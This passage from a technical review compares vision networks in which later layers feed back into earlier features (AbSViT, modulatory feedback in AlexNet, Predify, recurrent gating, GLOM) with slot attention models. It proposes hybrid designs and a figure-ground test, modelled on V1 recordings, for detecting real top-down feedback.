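Slot-TTA can change how its encoder responds to a scene only by retraining its weights on that scene. Other networks keep their weights fixed and send activity from later layers back to earlier ones, so their early features change while they process the image. These networks pass the dependency test, but none of them contains slots. None of the slot models from 2025 and 2026 discussed so far reruns its encoder on the same image with the slots as an input. The combinations suggested below are therefore untested.

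### Running a transformer twice

Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023), in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis*, built AbSViT, a vision transformer that processes every image twice. It works in four steps:

1. The transformer processes the image as usual and produces a final vector zᵢ for each patch i.
2. The model compares each final vector with a prior vector ξ, which represents what to look for, and rescales it: zᵢ ← α · sim(ξ, zᵢ) · zᵢ. Here sim is the cosine similarity with negative values set to zero, and α sets the strength of the feedback.
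3. Linear decoders, one for each layer, turn the rescaled vectors into top-down vectors.
4. The transformer processes the image again, and self-attention in each layer now uses valueᵢ + top-downᵢ instead of valueᵢ alone.

Self-modulating slot attention also changes values, but only in the slot module, which runs after the encoder has finished. AbSViT changes the values in the encoder's own layers, which alters what each layer passes on, including the vectors from which the next layer computes its queries and keys. Only the patch vectors that enter the first layer stay the same.

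The second pass brings fairly small improvements. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, it raised the accuracy of a very small transformer from 72.5 to 74.1 per cent. A larger transformer improved only from 80.8 to 81.0 per cent, while its computation rose from 17.2 to 38.9 billion operations. When a caption supplied the prior, the right photograph was the top result in 45.3 per cent of searches, up from 42.4 per cent.

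Shi and colleagues also tried simpler versions of the small model. Feeding the final vectors back without comparing them to a prior gave 73.4 per cent, and rescaling them without feeding them back gave 72.8 per cent. More than half the improvement therefore seems to come from the feedback, although the feedback versions do more computation.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the image from the signal entering the first layer. The decoder reconstructed the whole image from the ordinary signal and nothing recognisable from the top-down signal. It reconstructed only the foreground object from the sum of the two, so the feedback selects from what is already in the image rather than supplying a picture of its own.

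In a slot model, a slot could take the place of the prior vector. Slot attention would run on the features from the first pass, and the second pass would favour the patches that match the slot. With one prior per pass, seven slots would need seven extra passes. A design that sends back a single vector for each patch, the average of the slots weighted by their shares of that patch, would need only one extra encoder pass. That pass and one extra run of slot attention would raise DINOSAUR's computation from 47.3 to about 81 billion operations.

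This would help little with the hidden frame of the bicycle. AbSViT computes the top-down vector for each patch from that patch's own final vector. Where the board covers the frame, the final vector represents a board, so a prior for bicycles would mostly suppress it. The original slot attention decoder could help, because it draws a complete image from each slot before blending them. But its training error depends on the blended image, so training does little to make it draw hidden parts correctly.

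### Multiplying the early response

Konkle and Alvarez (2023), in *Cognitive Steering in Deep Neural Networks via Long-Range Modulatory Feedback Connections*, added feedback to AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers. Their fullest version has five feedback connections, including one from the output to the fourth layer and one from the fourth layer to the first. On each pass after the first, a layer that receives feedback computes

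outputₚ₊₁ = L(inputₚ₊₁) × (1 + Fₚ)

L is the layer's usual operation, and Fₚ is a feedback signal computed from later layers on pass p. Learned weights determine which early channels each late channel strengthens or weakens. If Fₚ is zero, the layer responds as it would without feedback.

The researchers tested the network on pairs of photographs, placed side by side or overlaid. They replaced the feedback from the output layer with the average output for one of the two categories and tripled the feedback's strength. Recognition of that category rose from 24.5 to 68.9 per cent for photographs side by side and from 5.1 to 51.8 per cent for overlaid ones. The network recognised 82.2 per cent of the same photographs when they were presented singly.

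This is close to a dependency test, because the experimenters overwrote a late signal while holding the image fixed. They measured the result mainly at the output, but the substituted vector could reach the output only by changing earlier layers. In Lamme's theory, the system's own later stages supply the signal, as they can in this network. With its ordinary feedback, the network classified photographs more accurately on the second pass than on the first. Its match to recordings from V1 neurons also improved, from a correlation of 0.492 to 0.531, although its match to V2 got slightly worse.

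When the experimenters steered the network towards a category that was not in the image, it almost never output that category. Versions that added the feedback instead of multiplying by it made this mistake more often, probably because addition can excite a silent unit and multiplication cannot. Wyatte and colleagues propose that feedback in the brain excites units for the bicycle's hidden frame, which multiplicative feedback cannot do for the same reason. A designer therefore has to choose between a network that can fill in missing parts and one that seldom detects things that aren't there.

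The feedback from AlexNet's output is the same at every location, so it can't favour the left-hand bicycle over an identical one on the right. Slots could supply a signal that varies with location:

Fₙ = Σₖ aₙₖ G(sₖ)

G is a small learned network that turns a slot into a gain, and aₙₖ is slot k's share of location n. In the worked example of slot attention, the first round gives slots 1 and 2 shares of 0.599 and 0.401 of the feature (2, 0). If G produces gains of (0.2, −0.2) for slot 1 and (−0.2, 0.2) for slot 2, the feature's first entry grows by about 4 per cent and the feature becomes (2.08, 0). Every slot would then read this same altered feature, whereas self-modulating slot attention gives each slot its own rescaled copy. The second entry stays at zero whatever the gain. In the earlier version of this example, adding a tenth of the averaged slots made the second entry nonzero, giving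 (2.10, 0.10).

### Predicting the layer below

Additive feedback is central to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience on which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, describe software that adds such predictions to an already trained convolutional network. After an ordinary forward pass, each layer n updates its activity eₙ over several steps:

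eₙ(t+1) = β · forward(eₙ₋₁(t+1)) + λ · dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ) · eₙ(t) − α · ∇errorₙ₋₁(t)

The term with β is the usual input from below. The vector dₙ is the next layer's prediction of what layer n should contain, and λ sets its influence. The third term keeps some of the layer's previous activity, and the last adjusts the layer to better predict the layer below. By default, β is 0.8, λ is 0.1 and α is 0.01. The image and all the weights stay constant.

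If Wₙ is the linear map that turns the activity of layer n + 1 into the prediction dₙ, then

∂eₙ(t+1) / ∂eₙ₊₁(t) = λWₙ

The corresponding derivative is zero for slot attention, but here it is non-zero unless λ or the map is zero. The influence moves down one layer per step, so a change in the fifth layer takes four steps to reach the first.

Suppose a unit's input from below and its previous activity are both 1, and ignore the small error term. If the layer above predicts 2, the unit moves to 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1, and if the layer above predicts 0, it moves to 0.9. The unit's local input is the same in both cases, as a V1 neuron's is when the same texture belongs first to a figure and then to the background. A unit with no input and no previous activity would move to 0.2 if the layer above predicted 2, so this kind of feedback could fill in the bicycle's frame.

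Choksi and colleagues added these steps to two standard networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Both became more accurate on noisy photographs over successive steps and lost only a little accuracy on clean ones. In every layer they measured, the features of a noisy photograph moved towards those of the clean version, which the network had not been shown. The researchers had trained the feedback weights only to reconstruct clean images.

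On a benchmark with 19 kinds of image corruption, the default coefficients reduced errors for four kinds of added noise, but the overall score improved only after the researchers tuned the coefficients. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the downward predictions, because the last term of the update could also clean up noise. Setting λ to zero and leaving α unchanged would separate the two effects. The researchers say their line of work is fairly unlikely to lead to sentient AI, but give no reasons.

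DINOSAUR would be easy to adapt to this scheme because its decoder already predicts the encoder's feature grid from the slots. After each run of slot attention, the model could replace every feature xₙ with (1 − λ)xₙ + λx̂ₙ, where x̂ₙ is the decoder's prediction, and run slot attention again. Each repetition would take about 13.6 billion operations, nearly all of them in the decoder. This would change only the features from the encoder's last layer. Changing earlier layers would require more decoders and another pass through the layers above. The feedback could also reinforce mistakes. If one slot had captured two neighbouring bicycles, its prediction might make their features more alike and the bicycles even harder to separate.

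### Gating one object at a time

Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, built a network with a feature pathway running up and an attention pathway running down. *Nature Communications* published the paper in May 2026. At each layer l, the attention pathway combines features with signals from above into an attention map Zₗ, which gates the features at the next step:

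Xₗ₊₁(t) = layerₗ[(1 + 0.5 Zₗ(t−1)) × Xₗ(t)]

The entries of Zₗ lie between −1 and 1, so the gates lie between 0.5 and 1.5. At the first step the attention maps are flat and carry no information about the image.

The experiment closest to the recordings from V1 used curve tracing. A dot appeared for two steps, followed for three steps by two curves, one of which passed through the dot's position. The network had to attend to that curve and then to a second dot at the end of it. By moving the first dot, the researchers could make the same curve the target in one trial and the distractor in another. They compared the responses of units in the first layer with an index,

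(T − D) / (T + D)

where T is the response when the curve is the target and D the response when it is the distractor. The median was 0.43, which means that a typical unit responded about two and a half times as strongly to the target. A similar experiment on V1 in macaques gave 0.27, but with a slightly different index. *Object Based Attention Through Internal Gating* (2021) puts the usual effect of object-based attention on neurons at 5 to 30 per cent, so the model probably exaggerates it.

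The first-layer units received the same local input in both conditions, so this is good evidence that later stages changed early features. However, the dot marked the relevant curve, so the evidence concerns attention. In monkeys, figure-ground modulation also occurs when no cue marks the figure.

Salehi and colleagues studied figure and ground in another network, which they trained to classify shapes, colours and textures without showing it where the objects were. They compared a coloured object on a blank background with a blank object on a coloured background. The object's edge always split the receptive field in half, so rotating one display by 180 degrees made the two identical within the receptive field. Units in the feature pathway responded to this local content, while those in the attention pathway responded to which side the object was on, regardless of which side was coloured.

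The second group therefore had a figure signal, but its units receive input from the whole scene and belong to a separate pathway. The comparison for the feature units used their activity before attention had acted on it. The experiment therefore shows where a figure signal could come from, but not that it reaches the early features.

This network has one attention map per layer and processes objects one at a time. With two steps for each of up to three digits, it classified all the digits correctly in 95 per cent of cases. A slot model could also process objects one at a time by turning one slot's shares into gates, running the encoder, updating that slot and moving to the next. This would require an encoder pass for every slot, but each pass could produce features specific to one object.

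### Hinton's columns

Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, proposed a more thorough change. The paper describes an imaginary system, GLOM, in which every image location has a column of about five vectors. In a picture of a face, one column might represent a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. At every step, the vector eₗ(x) at level l and location x becomes a weighted average of four things:

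eₗ(x) ← w₁ · up(eₗ₋₁(x)) + w₂ · down(eₗ₊₁(x)) + w₃ · eₗ(x) + w₄ · neighboursₗ(x)

An "up" neural network predicts the vector from the level below, and a "down" network predicts it from the level above. The "down" network also receives the location, so it can predict a nose in one place and a mouth in another from the same face vector. The last term averages the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, giving more weight to similar ones.

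Hinton contrasts this with his own earlier capsule networks, in which each part's vote stays fixed during routing. A circle that might be an eye has no orientation, and its place in the face depends on whether it is the left or right eye, but its capsule still has to vote despite this uncertainty. In GLOM, the circle's vector could start out imprecise and become more precise, along with its contribution to the face, as the face level and neighbouring columns supplied context.

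GLOM has no slots. All the locations on one bicycle would gradually come to share nearly the same object-level vector, forming what Hinton calls an island. Slot attention could still take these vectors as input, but ordinary clustering might be enough if the islands were clear enough. The feedback would have taken place inside the columns before either step.

GLOM might not change the earliest features. Hinton suggests using a convolutional network to compute the lowest vector in each column. The columns could revise that vector, but the basic update doesn't change the features computed inside the convolutional network. If that network were deep, GLOM would also have a fixed encoder, and its levels would exchange information only above it.

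GLOM has proved difficult to build. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) tested a small version whose lowest layer holds symbols for ellipses, and varied the weights of the bottom-up and top-down connections. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, still call an implementation "elusive". They proposed one in 2024, but its internal vectors became too similar when they trained it to classify images, and it failed at dense segmentation. They say their new version can represent five levels of a face, and leave the measurements to a later paper.

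### Objects marked in the features themselves

Modi and Rawat also mention rotating features and AKOrN, a kind of artificial neuron based on synchronisation, as two designs that represent objects without slots. Broadly, each unit has a direction, or phase, as well as a strength. The strength can show how clearly a feature is present, and units with matching phases belong to the same object.

A network could also separate objects by giving its features phases as well as strengths. Two identical bicycles could produce equally strong features with different phases, so the network could separate them where slot attention would struggle. Grouping would then be a change in the features themselves, and the question of whether slots send feedback to them would not arise.

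The dependency test still applies to the layers. If units synchronise only with others in their own layer, the recurrence is lateral, no matter how much it changes the early features. The network has feature-changing feedback only if phases in a later layer can shift phases in an earlier one.

### Lateral and top-down connections compared

Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Neural Mechanisms for Perceptual Grouping*, tested whether the two kinds of recurrence serve different functions. In both of their tasks, the network has to decide whether two dots lie on the same object. In Pathfinder, the objects are long, winding curves with no standard shape, so the network has to follow each curve from one piece to the next. In cluttered ABC, the objects are two distorted letters that usually overlap. Following the strokes doesn't help there, because it leads from one letter into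 the other, but information about letter shapes does.

The researchers built a convolutional network with lateral and top-down connections, then made versions without one or both. They trained all the networks on the same limited number of images, 60,000 for the curves and 45,000 for the letters.

| Connections | Winding curves | Overlapping letters |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | Struggled | Struggled |
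| Lateral added | Solved | Struggled, even at the easiest level |
| Top-down added | Got worse as the curves got longer | Solved |
| Both added | Solved | Solved |

When they ran for one step instead of eight, the lateral network failed on the curves and the top-down network failed on the letters, so both needed the recurrence. When the letters did not touch, or differed in brightness, every version could do the task. Top-down connections therefore seem to help mainly when local cues don't show where one object ends and the next begins.

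Feedback is not strictly necessary for these tasks. A feedforward network with 50 layers solved the curve task and, with four times as many training images, the letter task. The comparison shows which connections make a task easy to learn from limited data. The recurrent networks' mistakes were also more like people's. On the hardest letters, the network with both kinds of connection accounted for 63 per cent of the explainable variation in human answers, while the two feedforward networks that solved the task accounted for 32 and 25 per cent.

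The early features of both the top-down network and the lateral network change from step to step, but only the top-down network passes the dependency test. Slot attention's lateral competition is among slots, so it can't trace a curve through the feature map as the lateral network did.

The result also qualifies the finding of Doerig and colleagues, whose network with top-down connections failed to show uncrowding. Top-down connections can help a great deal when the training task calls for them. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, a study of networks that combine sight and sound, also found that different arrangements of feedback made otherwise identical networks behave differently. A designer who connects slots to an encoder therefore also has to decide where to put the connections and what task to train them on.

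### A figure-ground test for networks

A network can pass the dependency test with a connection that is too weak to matter or whose effects are unrelated to objects. The experiments on V1 suggest a stricter four-part test that would suit any slot model with feedback into its encoder.

The experimenter records the network's early units while showing it pairs of displays like Lamme's, but with figure and background regions of equal size, as in Van Ham and colleagues' experiment. The figure signal Mₗ(t) is again the response to figure minus the response to background, now for layer l at step t. The change since the first pass, Mₗ(t) − Mₗ(0), is the evidence of recurrence. In an early convolutional layer, the experimenter can work out which pixels can affect a unit on the first pass and keep them identical in both displays, so Mₗ(0) should be zero. This fails if the network normalises its activity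 over the whole image, because a distant change would then alter every unit slightly.

The experimenter can clamp the slots, holding them at their starting values while everything else runs. If the figure signal still develops, it comes from somewhere else, such as lateral connections in the encoder. The experimenter can also show the figure display and insert the slots that the network formed for the background display. If the slots are responsible, the early response should shift towards its value for background.

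Setting the feedback to zero, without changing the number of steps, corresponds to silencing V4 while recording from V1. A network trained with feedback may behave oddly without it, so a drop in performance would be hard to interpret. A useful control is to feed back the signal from an unrelated image at the same strength.

To test whether later stages use the change, an experimenter can let the feedback alter the early features as usual but give the later layers and the slots the original ones. If the network groups the scene just as well, the change made no difference to grouping. The experimenter can also cut the feedback and insert early features saved from a run that had it. If the change is useful, grouping should recover.

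The designs differ in what they should show. These are predictions from how each network is built, not measurements.

| Network | Figure signal in early layers on the first pass | Further change at later steps | With feedback cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention on a small convolutional encoder | None where receptive fields are small | None | No feedback to cut |
| Slot attention on a vision transformer | Likely | None | No feedback to cut |
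| Convolutional network with early lateral connections | None where receptive fields are small | Possible | No feedback to cut |
| Predictive coding, as in Predify | None where receptive fields are small | Possible, and later in lower layers | Mostly disappears |
| AbSViT | Likely | Possible on the second pass | Second pass matches the first |

A vision transformer probably shows a figure signal on its first pass because self-attention gives each patch information about the rest of the image. Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect a strong signal. They treat self-attention as rebuilding its input from a set of templates, and each template they displayed covered a single object or region.

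At that point, no later layer has influenced an earlier one. If the signal grows from layer to layer, a graph of it against depth could look much like a graph of V1's late enhancement over time, but each value would come from a different set of units.

An experimenter can distinguish one-way refinement from feedback by measuring the same layer at each step. Suppose the figure signal in a transformer's sixth layer is 0.3 on the first pass. In an ordinary slot model, it will stay at 0.3 through every round of slot attention. If it rises to 0.5 on a second pass and returns to 0.3 when the experimenter cuts the feedback, then the feedback contributed 0.2.
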